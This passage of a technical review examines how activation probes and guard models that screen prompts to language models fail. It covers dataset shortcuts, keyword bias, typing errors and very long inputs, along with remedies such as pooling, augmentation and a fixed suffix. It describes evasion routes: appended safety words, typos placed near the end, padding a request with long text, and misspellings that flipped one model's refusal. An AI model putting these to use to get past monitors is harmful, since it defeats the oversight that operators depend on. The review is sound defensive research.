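These probes can therefore flag a prompt that has no harmful content. But GPT-4o's instructions were to choose words that sounded or looked like the originals, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. A language model may partly recover the original meaning from such a phrase, as it would from a misspelling. The paper also reports no human check that the altered prompts were harmless, whereas Eiras and colleagues had a person relabel their rewritten replies.

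The third control addresses some of these doubts. In it, GPT-4o reworded the altered prompts while keeping their new, harmless meaning. In the table below, the harmless training prompts come from Alpaca, and each cell gives results for AdvBench, then HarmBench.

| Model | Original harmful prompts | Content replaced | Content replaced, then paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% / 98.6% | 24.4% / 24.5% | 82.7% / 90.5% |
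| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% / 99.3% | 20.6% / 21.0% | 96.0% / 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% / 99.5% | 26.4% / 36.5% | 99.8% / 100.0% |

The paraphrases were meant to preserve the prompts' meaning, so the recovery suggests that phrasing caused the false alarms. It is weaker evidence that the probes can recognise a harmless request, because they labelled most unfamiliar prompts harmless, including harmful ones. A probe that flagged only the harmful dataset's usual phrasing would score 100% on the paraphrases. GPT-4o may also have smoothed out the odd word choices while rewording the prompts, so the paraphrases may have changed more than sentence form.

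The replaced-content prompts put harmless content in the phrasing of the harmful dataset, which is one of the two combinations missing from training. The other, harmful content in the phrasing of the harmless dataset, matters more for catching misuse. Wang and colleagues didn't test it, though they could have done so by paraphrasing the original harmful prompts. The low detection rates on HarmBench and AdvBench are indirect evidence that the probes would fail this test.

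### Alarming words in harmless questions

The researchers also tested the probes on the safe part of XSTest, which consists of harmless questions that use alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes wrongly flagged between 40% and 80% of these questions as harmful.

Wang and colleagues attribute these errors to trigger words. But many XSTest prompts are short questions about how to do something, and the probes may have reacted to that form. Comparing each prompt with a version that changes only the alarming word, for example from "kill" to "stop", would separate the two causes.

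The models themselves did much better when the researchers asked them directly whether a prompt was malicious. Three of them classified between 96.5% and 100% of prompts correctly in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, without training on any of these datasets. The models therefore had the information needed to judge these prompts, even though the probes did not use it. The researchers report no such figures for the altered prompts or XSTest, so it is unclear how well the models would have handled these harder cases.

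### Whether the data or the probe is at fault

The main objection to these experiments is that the training data made the failure almost inevitable. All the harmful prompts came from one source and all the harmless ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. With fewer than 1,000 training prompts and thousands of activation values for each, many rules would have fitted the labels. The LessWrong experiments that set features against each other suggest that probes trained on such data learn whichever difference is larger in the activations, which is rarely harm. A developer who trained on many datasets might get a much better probe from the same activations.

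*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested probes on a much broader collection of about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. Malicious prompts made up 47% of the collection and included harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secret information and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model processes, such as an email.

Developers usually test a classifier by cross-validation. They mix all the data, divide it into five parts, and test a classifier on each part after training it on the other four. Every test prompt then comes from a source that also appears in training. Leave-one-dataset-out testing changes how the data is divided:

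1. Choose one dataset, such as HarmBench, and set all of it aside.
2. Train a new probe on all the other datasets.
3. Test that probe on the dataset from step 1.
4. Repeat these steps until every dataset has been the test set once.

The score for dataset Dᵢ is

scoreᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ),

where f₋ᵢ is the probe trained without Dᵢ, and M is a measure such as accuracy. AUC requires both harmful and harmless examples, and 11 of the datasets had only one label, so Fomin also pooled the predictions from all the test sets and computed a single AUC.

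For Llama 3.1 8B, AUC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. It did not show up on the datasets' official test sets, where AUC was 0.997, because those prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts. On the jayavibhav dataset, for example, accuracy was 94.5% on the official test set but 69.1% when the whole dataset was left out of training.

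David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, repeated the procedure with 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts, training on 28 datasets each time. Their paper is mainly about typing errors, but even before the researchers added any, AUC fell from 0.998 in cross-validation to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the probe's design. These figures are averages over only the seven datasets with both labels.

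The loss was larger at a strict threshold. In cross-validation, the simplest probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts at a 1% false positive rate. On the seven new datasets it caught an average of 38.9%, even though the researchers reset the threshold for each one.

### What more training datasets changed

All three studies tested final-layer Llama 3.1 8B probes on three of the same datasets, none of which was used to train the probes. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified correctly.

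| Unseen dataset | One pair of datasets (Wang) | 16 datasets (Fomin) | 28 datasets (David) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (harmless) | 86.0% or 94.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| AdvBench (harmful) | 41.7% or 15.2% | 90.8% | 96.0% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 29.0% or 7.5% | 42.8% | 43.0% |

In the first column, the harmful training prompts came from BeaverTailsEval for the first figure and ForbiddenQuestions for the second. The studies also differ in training set size and classifier type, so the number of datasets may not explain all of the improvement.

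The objection is largely right about AdvBench, where broader training data turned a failing probe into a good one, but it explains less about HarmBench. David and colleagues trained five probe designs on 28 datasets. The simplest design, which is the one in the table, still missed 57% of HarmBench, and the other four missed between 32% and 48%. The two broader studies are also less independent of each other than they might seem, because they come from the same company, Zenity, share an author and use many of the same datasets.

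Even the success on AdvBench may depend on having a similar dataset in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of direct harmful requests and produce similar activations. When Fomin removed both from training, average accuracy on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Leave-one-dataset-out testing can therefore still overestimate performance on a new kind of prompt if the training data includes a dataset similar to the held-out one.

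False alarms could be just as severe. All five probe designs in the study by David and colleagues flagged more than 97% of the prompts in APIGen-MT, a set of harmless conversations in which a model uses software tools. Several of the malicious datasets contain attacks on models that use tools, so the probes may have associated the format with attacks. On xLAM, another harmless tool-use dataset, the simplest probe flagged 92.7% of prompts, while one of the more complex designs flagged only 0.5%. That design still flagged more than 97% of APIGen-MT, so changing the architecture did not reliably fix the problem.

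Training on more diverse data also has mixed results for guard models. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) found that it reliably improved detection on some unseen test sets, including one on scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims), but had little effect or made detection worse on others.

### What a drop on a new dataset can mean

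A probe may do poorly on an unseen dataset even if it didn't rely on phrasing. The new dataset may contain a kind of harm that was absent from training, or its creators may have defined harm differently. For example, one of Fomin's datasets counts prompts aimed at political bias as attacks, which a probe trained on weapons and hacking would be unlikely to flag. Pooling predictions can also lower AUC, because each test set has its own probe and a score of 0.7 from one may not mean the same as 0.7 from another.

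Fomin looked for more direct evidence of shortcuts by training a classifier to guess which dataset a prompt came from, using final-layer activations. It was right 89.1% of the time, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset. A safety probe could therefore easily use a prompt's source as a cue, especially when everything from that source has the same label. However, the drop also occurred on five datasets with a reasonable mix of labels, where accuracy fell by an average of 12.5 points.

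Another analysis measured how much each feature's weight depended on a single dataset. Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. For feature j, with weight wⱼ in a classifier trained on everything and weight wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ in one trained without dataset i, the retention is

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ).

A value near 1 means that the weight stays about the same whichever dataset is removed, and a low value means that at least one dataset was responsible for most of it. With a cutoff of 0.5, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights in Llama 3.1 8B (28%) were shortcuts. Stricter and looser cutoffs gave shares from 14% to 56%, so the exact share is not very informative.

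Removing those 14 features changed AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried similar information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the identified shortcuts caused the drop.

Before training the probe, Fomin removed information about the source more broadly by deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the datasets. Average accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points, compared with 0.02 points after deleting 16 random directions. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one set of malicious emails but fell by 34.4 on one set of tool attacks. Average accuracy probably fell because some directions that identify a dataset also help to identify harm. None of the seven remedies that Fomin tried, including reweighting the data and training the probe to hide the source, improved average accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

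### Keywords and questions in guard models

Guard models can learn sentence form too, as Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, found in a workshop paper on models that read prompts. They started with the training data of WildGuard, much of which is synthetic. To find words associated with a label, they used local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log[p(y | w) / p(y)].

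Here p(w, y) is how often word w and label y occur together. The logarithm is positive when the label is more likely given the word, and the first factor gives more weight to common words. A rare word that always appears in harmful prompts can therefore score lower than a common word that is less strongly linked to them.

The five strongest signs of a safe prompt were the question mark and the words "I", "What", "How" and "can", while words such as "Write", "Generate" and "Create" were associated with harm. The pattern is reversed in a training set that combines ForbiddenQuestions with Alpaca, where the questions are harmful and the instructions harmless. Sentence form can evidently predict either label, depending on how developers assemble the data.

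Tasawong and colleagues then checked whether guard models used these words. They combined 1 to 100 words associated with harm into meaningless prompts, which a guard should pass. WildGuard and another guard model, NemoGuard, generally flagged more of these prompts as the number of words grew, unlike with prompts made of random words.

In a second test, they appended words associated with safety to 683 harmful prompts from ORBench, a benchmark for excessive refusals, without changing the requests themselves. WildGuard missed 20 of the altered prompts and NemoGuard missed 135, up from about 5 and 40, judging by the guards' recall on the unaltered benchmark. NemoGuard's miss rate therefore rose from roughly 6% to 20%. An attacker could add such a string of words, though an ordinary user never would.

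Keyword counts also help explain WildGuard's uneven results across benchmarks. Safe prompts in its training data contained twice as many words associated with safety as with harm. ORBench's safe prompts had the opposite ratio, and only 39.9% of the prompts that WildGuard flagged there were harmful, compared with 98.4% on XSTest, where the safe prompts resembled the training data. The comparison is rough because these percentages also depend on the proportion of harmful prompts in each benchmark, and ORBench's safe prompts are intended to look harmful.

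XSTest also shows that the shortcut has limits. WildGuard caught 91.5% of XSTest's harmful prompts, even though they contained far more words associated with safety (36.2%) than with harm (13.5%). A guard that only counted keywords would have let most of them through.

The researchers tried to correct the bias without retraining. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps its keywords, and ran the guard on the result. They then subtracted part of that score from the original one:

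corrected score = f(x) − α · λ · f(shuffled x),

where α sets the strength of the correction and λ depends on the share of keywords in the prompt. At full strength, correcting for words associated with harm raised WildGuard's average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for words associated with safety had the opposite effect, raising recall to 95.0% and lowering precision to 65.1%.

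The best setting raised average F1 only from 79.6% to 80.8%. Subtracting the keyword effect also removed correct verdicts that had depended on it, and the correction could not make up for the guard's inability to recognize intent. Tasawong and colleagues therefore recommend addressing shortcuts during training, with more varied data and learning methods that focus on what the user wants.

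## Typing errors and activation probes

Typing errors can mislead a probe even on prompts from the datasets it was trained on. They are a much smaller change than a new dataset, which can differ from the training data in topic, source and phrasing all at once. David and colleagues found that about three ordinary errors per message cut the share of malicious prompts their probe caught from 97.4% to 85.4%, at a 1% false positive rate, although the monitored model still understood nearly all of the messages.

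The probe monitors inputs, classifying the user's message as malicious or benign from the activation at its last token, before the model has written anything. Part of the mechanism should also apply to outputs. A model processes the tokens of its own reply in the same way as those of the user's message, so an odd token in a reply should also disturb the activations near it.

David and colleagues did not test how much this matters for replies. Models rarely make typing errors unless a user asks for them, so a change in the final punctuation or closing line seems a more likely disturbance. Output probes also don't have to depend on one token. For example, the probes that Cunningham and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* average their scores over a sliding window.

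### How far a typo moves an activation

The researchers took 100 general prompts of 100 to 300 words, replaced a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, and compared the activations with and without the error. At the mistyped token, the activation vector kept almost the same length but rotated by 43 to 56 degrees on average. This held at several depths in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The researchers used only typos that left the word with the same number of tokens, so the rotation did not come from the model splitting the word differently.

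The effect fades quickly. About ten tokens later, the change was less than 15% of its size at the typo. What matters to the probe is the rotation that remains at the end of the message, where it takes its reading. For Llama's final layer, the averages were:

| Change | Tokens before the reading | Rotation at the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Missing space | 10 | 3.4° |
| Wrong letter | 10 | 4.7° |
| Question mark to full stop | 1 | 7.9° |
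| Question mark to slash | 1 | 26.4° |
| A different prompt | | 34.6° |

The paper's discussion gives a rotation of 43 to 56 degrees for both the mistyped token and the end of the message, but the measurements behind that range are from the mistyped token. Short messages are more vulnerable to typos because every word is near the end. Changing "France" to "Crance" in a six-word question about the country's capital rotated the activation by 44.2 degrees at the position where it was read.

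The effects of typos also add up. Two typos about two tokens apart had roughly 1.6 times the effect of one. When they were further apart, the effect after the second typo was 1.8 to 2.0 times that of one.

Models seem to repair typos internally, which may be why the activations settle. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) asked models to name a word from its definition and looked for neurons that were more active when the definition contained a typo. Switching off the top 0.5% of these neurons in Gemma 2 2B cut accuracy on mistyped definitions from 86% to 73%, while switching off random neurons made no real difference. Accuracy on correctly typed definitions also fell, from 100% to 84%, so these neurons do more than repair typos.

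Distance alone doesn't explain the effect of final punctuation, because a slash, which is an unusual way to end a question, moved the activation over three times as far as a full stop in the same place. Punctuation may also carry more information than it appears to. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that models often store information about the context in punctuation marks and common filler words, and that removing these made models less accurate, especially on long texts.

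### From an angle to a score

A linear probe's raw score for an activation x is w · x + b. If an error changes x to x′, the score changes by w · (x′ − x). When both vectors have length R and the angle between them is θ, they form two equal sides of a triangle, and the third side has length

|x′ − x| = 2R sin(θ/2).

The score can therefore change by at most |w| · 2R sin(θ/2). The last column below uses an illustrative value of 10 for |w| · R.

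| Rotation | Distance moved | Largest possible change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.17R | 1.7 |
| 30° | 0.52R | 5.2 |
| 50° | 0.85R | 8.5 |

Suppose a malicious prompt scores +2 and the probe flags anything above zero. A rotation of 10 degrees could reduce the score to 0.3, and the probe would still flag the prompt. A rotation of 30 degrees could reduce it to −3.2, and the probe would miss the prompt.

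These worst cases occur only if the activation moves exactly along w. Llama 3.1 8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction typically has about 1/64 of its length along w. A 30-degree rotation in a random direction would then change the score by about 0.08.

The score changes were very uneven. On the scale from 0 to 1, the median malicious prompt's score did not change, but one in 20 fell by 0.49 or more. Scores close to 1 barely respond to small changes in the activation, which probably explains part of the unevenness. But for some prompts, the errors clearly moved the activation in a direction that affects the probe's score.

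### Why a new threshold doesn't restore detection

For the main test, David and colleagues combined up to five errors near the end of each message:

- a full stop in place of the final question mark
- a wrong letter in the last word
- a wrong letter in a word at least three places earlier
- a capital letter in the wrong place
- a missing or extra final full stop

In *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, its own summary of the study, Zenity Labs gives "steal the passwird" as an example of a typing error. Some errors did not fit some messages, so the average was 3.3 changed characters. The researchers trained a linear probe on correctly typed prompts from their 29 datasets and tested it with cross-validation.

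| Measure | Correctly typed | With errors |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.9980 | 0.9925 |
| Detection at a 1% false positive rate | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Detection at a 5% false positive rate | 99.5% | 96.7% |

AUC fell by only 0.55 points, while the share of malicious prompts that the probe missed at the strict threshold rose from 2.6% to 14.6%. AUC averages the detection rate over all false positive rates, so a 12-point drop in detection at false positive rates below 1% lowers it by just 0.12 points.

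The researchers measured the 85.4% detection rate after resetting the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of the mistyped harmless prompts. At a 5% false positive rate, the probe caught 96.7%, still below the original 97.4%. To restore the original detection rate, an operator would have to accept more than 5,000 false alarms per 100,000 harmless messages instead of 1,000. The errors mainly made the scores of malicious and harmless prompts overlap more, and moving the threshold can't undo that.

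Scores for malicious prompts fell by 0.053 on average and scores for harmless prompts rose by 0.021, so a deployed probe that kept its old threshold would probably miss more attacks and raise more false alarms.

A more complex classifier, a small neural network that used the same token's activation, lost 12.5 points, about as much as the linear probe. David and colleagues therefore looked at changing the training data or where the probe reads activations. The table shows how many points of detection each version lost at a 1% false positive rate. The last column shows a harsher test, in which every second word had a wrong letter.

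| Probe | Errors near the end | Errors in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Last token, trained on mistyped prompts | 3.7 | Not tested |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Average over the whole message | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Weighted average (attention) | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Highest-scoring tokens (maximum) | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Last token of a fixed suffix | 0.6 | Not tested |

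### Training on mistyped prompts

With data augmentation, the probe still reads the last token but trains on prompts that contain typing errors. Each training prompt received a random mix of one to four types of error. The labels stayed the same, so training penalised any weights that let the errors change the verdict. In the formula, this turns w away from the directions in which errors move the activation.

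Augmentation recovered 8.4 of the 12 lost points without reducing detection on correctly typed prompts. Part of the remaining loss may come from the wrong letter earlier in the message, an error that was in the test but not in training. But detection was also only 93.8% when the sole error was a slash in place of the final full stop, which was in training. Some of the directions in which errors move the activation may also carry information about intent. A linear probe made insensitive to such a direction would lose some of that information.

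The method adds no computation when the probe is running, but during training the developer has to compute new activations for the altered prompts, about 135,000 in each round of cross-validation in this study. The developer also has to guess which errors users will make, and the study doesn't show whether the training helps with kinds of errors it didn't include.

### Pooling over many tokens

Pooling combines the activations of many tokens into one output. The pooling designs that David and colleagues tested come from Google's work on probes for its Gemini models. These designs perform differently because some only dilute the effect of typing errors, while others can also give more weight to the tokens that are still intact.

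Suppose a probe averages over N tokens, and errors shift k of them by the same amount δ. If the other tokens do not move, the average shifts by

(k/N) · δ.

In a 200-token message, three mistyped tokens near the end would shift the average by only 1.5% of δ, while errors in half the tokens would shift it by 50% of δ. This is consistent with the results for averaging over the whole message, which lost 0.3 points when a few errors were near the end and 16.8 when half the message was misspelled. The last-token probe lost less in the second case than in the first, probably because most of the misspellings were too far from the last token to affect its reading much.

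An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, so it can give less to damaged ones. A maximum probe uses the highest-scoring tokens, so one intact phrase that reveals the user's intent may be enough. David and colleagues give this explanation for the two probes' advantage over plain averaging, but their results don't show which tokens the probes relied on. Both probes lost just under four points from the spread-out errors. The gap between them is much smaller than the variation between test folds, so the study doesn't show which is better.

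Some evidence from outputs suggests that averaging helps with other kinds of shift. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained probes on models' answers to predict whether the answers were correct, not whether they were harmful, and did not test typing errors. On familiar data, averaging over the answer's tokens scored 0.58 and using only the last token scored 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the training data came from a different task, averaging scored 0.25 and the last token scored 0.09.

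To switch to pooling, a developer who already runs a last-token probe has to train a new classifier and change the monitoring system to collect activations from many tokens.

### Reading the activation after a fixed suffix

The third remedy keeps a simple linear probe but moves its reading to a point after the user's message. It uses the model's cache, where the model stores intermediate results for each token so that it doesn't have to recompute them:

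1. The model processes the user's message as usual.
2. The surrounding software adds a fixed text of about 30 tokens, and the model processes that too.
3. The probe classifies the activation at the end of the added text.
4. The software removes the added text from the cache, and the model writes its reply as if that text had never been there.

The added text is an instruction to "take a moment to carefully reflect on the message above" and give a complete and accurate answer. It puts roughly 30 tokens between the last possible error and the reading, so most of the rotation has faded by then. Placement also matters, since putting the text in a separate system message, as the researchers did, left about half as much rotation as putting it inside the user's message.

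A probe trained at this position caught 99.3% of malicious prompts when they had no typing errors and 98.7% when they did. This loss of 0.6 points is about a sixth of the loss after augmentation, although the paper calls the difference an order of magnitude. Both methods used the same prompts and the same type of classifier, so the comparison is fair for errors near the end. The researchers didn't try combining the two methods.

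The suffix's overhead is small but depends on how busy the server is. For a single request, the suffix added less than 4 milliseconds. When the server processed 32 requests together, it added 71 milliseconds to short prompts (about 35% of the original processing time) and 135 milliseconds to the longest ones (about 3%). It also needed 3.75 MB of memory per request. Monitoring a reply while the model writes it would add more overhead, because the suffix would have to be added and removed at every check.

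The advantage was less clear on unfamiliar data. When David and colleagues left whole datasets out of training, the suffix raised detection on correctly typed prompts from 38.9% to 47.2%. Typing errors lowered detection by 4.5 points with the suffix and 3.5 points without it, which is about the same share of each starting rate.

Even the gain on correctly typed prompts may depend on the datasets. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) compared several suffixes on nine unseen datasets of malicious prompts, measuring detection at a 1% false positive rate. Compared with no suffix, a neutral suffix much like the original one reduced detection on Llama 3.1 8B by 9.1 points, while a suffix that asked the model to classify the input as malicious or benign raised detection by 19.6 points. On Gemma-4-12B, the same two suffixes raised detection by 17.3 and 24.2 points, respectively.

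In the LessWrong experiments, naming the intended feature in an instruction hardly affected the probes, but those probes used only activations from the passage itself. Here the probe uses activations from after the instruction, so the model's response to the instruction can affect the result. David and Fomin did not repeat the test with typing errors, so nobody has shown that this more useful suffix is equally resistant to them.

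### Whether the errors leave intent unchanged

These changed verdicts are mistakes only if the typing errors don't change the meaning of the request. To check this, David and colleagues gave three models 100 prompts, half harmless and half malicious, with and without errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged from each pair of replies whether the model had understood both versions of the prompt as the same request, and whether the replies were substantively the same.

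| Errors | Same intent | Equivalent reply |
|---|---|---|
| A few near the end | 99% | 88% |
| Every second word | 91% | 66% |
| Both tests together | 94.6% | 76.6% |

The assumption holds better for the main result than the overall figure of 94.6% suggests. With a few errors near the end, Llama understood 98% of the malicious prompts the same way, and a change of meaning in 2% of prompts can't explain a 12-point loss. The assumption is weaker for the harsher test, where Llama understood only 84% of the harmless prompts the same way. But a garbled harmless request is usually still harmless, so this doesn't make the labels wrong.

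The check is limited because it relies on one judge model and all the malicious prompts were direct requests from HarmBench. The probe's data also included prompt injections, where a changed character could have a different effect.

Typing errors can also affect whether the model refuses. Llama refused to explain how to break into the Pentagon when the question was typed correctly, but described the building's security measures when every second word was misspelled. Zenity Labs suggests that such errors could weaken a model's safeguards as well as the probe. The evidence for a general effect is thin, because the refusal decision changed in 27 of 294 malicious pairs, 15 times toward compliance and 12 toward refusal.

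### One model and one set of errors

The researchers measured the rotation in three model families but tested the probes only on the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Another layer might give different results. When Stacey and colleagues changed the task, probes on the middle layer scored 0.25, while probes on the final layer scored −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

The probe tests also don't separate the typo itself from its effect on tokenisation. A wrong letter can split one familiar token into several unfamiliar ones. Tsuji and colleagues isolated the two effects by comparing mistyped text with correctly spelled text that they had split into the same number of tokens. A similar comparison would show whether a probe fails because of the misspelling or because of the way the word is split into tokens.

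The set of errors is a stress test and doesn't represent how people usually type. David and colleagues cite an estimate that over 40% of real inputs contain typing or grammatical errors. If 40% of malicious prompts contained errors as damaging as those in the test set, average detection would fall by about five points instead of 12. Most real messages probably have fewer errors near the end than the test messages do, but an attacker could easily add them to every message.

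## Long inputs and the misuse probes built for Gemini

Averaging activations over a whole message protected a probe against a few typing errors, but in a very long message it can also hide a harmful request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind dealt with this problem. Their activation probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that accepts about a million tokens at once. They leave probes on the model's outputs to future work, though much of the arithmetic of long texts applies to replies too. The findings informed the misuse probes that Google runs on its public Gemini products.

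### Test data that differs from the training data

The researchers trained the probes on about 3,200 prompts, nearly all of them short. They used separate validation data to choose each probe's threshold, then measured errors on nine test sets.

| Kind of prompt | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, ordinary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless security questions | Yes | No | Yes |
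| Harmless security conversations | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless, very long | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks, short | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks that develop over a conversation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks in known jailbreak formats | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks retold as stories | No | No | Yes |

The paper's breakdown of the training data by size lists no harmless security prompts, so it is unclear whether the final probes were trained on them.

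The sources differed even for the kinds of prompt that appear in all three columns. Ordinary harmless prompts came from one Google product for training and from another for validation and testing. The validation prompts were unrelated to coding, and the test prompts were all about it. This kept the researchers from tuning a threshold on the distribution they later tested on. Unlike David and colleagues, they did not reset the threshold for each test set, so their results include false alarms caused by a threshold that no longer fits.

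To build the long prompts, the researchers surrounded a short request with code from public repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. An attack could come at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The researchers built harmful and harmless prompts in a similar way, so length alone did little to distinguish them. They also discarded 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks because the underlying requests matched ones in the training data. The published percentages suggest that about 231 attacks remained in the test set, so each missed attack adds about 0.4 percentage points to the miss rate.

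### How length hides a harmful request

Suppose a probe scores each token and flags a prompt when the average is above zero. Suppose also that each token of a 50-token harmful request scores +4, and every other token scores −1.

| Length of prompt | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | (50 × 4 − 150) / 200 | +0.25 |
| 10,000 tokens | (50 × 4 − 9,950) / 10,000 | −0.975 |

The request is the same in both prompts, but the probe stops flagging it once the prompt reaches 250 tokens. A lower threshold would not help much, because a prompt with no harmful request would average −1, and the averages for ordinary prompts vary by far more than the remaining difference of 0.025.

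Taking the highest token score instead of the average solves this problem, because the maximum is +4 at any length. However, each extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If a harmless token exceeds the threshold with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n tokens does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1 in 100,000, the false alarm rate is about 1% for a 1,000-token prompt and 99.99% for a 900,000-token prompt. Keeping the longer prompt's rate at 1% would require a p of about 1 in 90 million. Neighbouring tokens have similar activations, so the real rate still rises with length but should do so more slowly than this.

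### Four ways to combine the tokens

Let xⱼ be the activation at token j of an n-token input. The attention, MultiMax and rolling-window probes first pass xⱼ through a small neural network to get yⱼ. The vectors w, q and v are learned, and h indexes the probe's heads, which are parallel copies that each have their own vectors.

A mean probe averages a linear score over all tokens:

(1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ.

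An attention probe takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the tokens:

Σₕ [Σⱼ exp(qₕ · yⱼ)(vₕ · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ · yⱼ)].

A MultiMax probe, which the researchers introduced, takes each head's highest value and adds them up:

Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ).

A rolling-window probe computes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten tokens, then takes the highest. For one head, with attention weights αⱼ, it is

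maxₜ [Σⱼ αⱼ(v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ αⱼ], where j runs from t − 9 to t.

The researchers chose this last design for further experiments. They also tested the moving-average probe that Cunningham and colleagues proposed for long inputs. At each token, this probe averages the new token's score with the previous running score. Its final score is the highest value the running score reaches.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
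|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax, 10 heads | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling window (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Attention delays dilution but doesn't prevent it, because every token keeps some weight. If each harmful token in the invented example had 20 times the weight of an ordinary one, the average would stay positive up to about 4,050 tokens, still a tiny fraction of the test prompts' length. The paper says at one point that attention probes flag too many long prompts, but its results show that they flag too few.

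The MultiMax probes raised too many false alarms on long prompts. If a head's values vary like independent draws from a normal distribution, its expected maximum rises from about 3.2 standard deviations for 1,000 tokens to 4.8 for 900,000. With 20 heads, the sum includes 20 such rises, but the threshold was chosen on short prompts. Random variation in the sum also grows with the number of heads, but more slowly. This may explain why the 20-head probe did so much worse, although MultiMax results also varied widely between training runs. Higher thresholds helped only partly. In an earlier version of the study, which gave missed attacks less weight when choosing thresholds, the 10-head probe flagged 3.3% of long harmless prompts and missed 3.9% of long attacks, but the 20-head probe still flagged 23.4% of long harmless prompts.

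A window reduces both faults. In the invented example, a real request fills a ten-token window with scores of +4. A single stray token at +4 among nine ordinary tokens at −1 gives an unweighted window average of (4 − 9)/10 = −0.5, which raises no alarm. The moving average would reach 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−1) = +1.5 at the same token and flag the prompt. A high attention weight on the stray token can undo some of the window's protection.

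### A new architecture or long training data

An attention probe trained on long prompts also worked, with slightly lower overall error than the selected probe, but training it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. The main difficulty is memory. In a model with 4,096 activation values per token, stored at two bytes each, the activations for a million-token prompt take up about 8 GB. Those for a whole dataset of such prompts do not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out.

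The extra computation may be acceptable for a developer who trains one probe and keeps it, but it matters more for a team that tries many designs. Kramár and colleagues tested about 2,500 probe architectures using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. AlphaEvolve independently arrived at designs based on maxima, and its best probe missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless prompts.

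The probes were trained only on short prompts, but results on long prompts influenced the choice of architecture, so the claim that these architectures generalise from short prompts alone needs some qualification. The scores that guided AlphaEvolve's search included errors on long prompts. The researchers developed the rolling-window design after seeing how MultiMax behaved, and chose it as their main probe partly on the basis of test results.

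The choice of architecture affected test error much more than the random starting point did. The researchers trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. This lowered the weighted test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, while the gap between the best architecture and the mean probe was 3.9 points. The selected probe beat the older designs in more than 99% of simulated repetitions of this procedure, but its differences from the other leading designs were no larger than chance would produce.

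### Hard negatives and the weighted error

A hard negative is a harmless example that closely resembles a harmful one. Here, hard negatives include questions about how a famous data breach happened, requests to check code for vulnerabilities, and exercises from security courses. They use the vocabulary of an attack but have no harmful intent, so a probe that reacts to security terms will flag them. Some are whole conversations that seem to build toward an attack but never reach one. Hard negatives supply the mix of harmless content and alarming form that training data often lacks.

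The selected probe flagged 6.7% of the short hard negatives and 11.5% of the conversations, compared with 0.7% of ordinary prompts. To choose a threshold, the researchers had to decide how bad each kind of error is. They minimised a weighted average,

Σᵢ wᵢeᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ,

where eᵢ is the error rate on dataset i. The stated weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. The high weight on ordinary prompts reflects how rare attacks are. If one prompt in 1,000 were a short attack, the selected probe would catch about 91 attacks in 100,000 prompts and raise about 700 false alarms.

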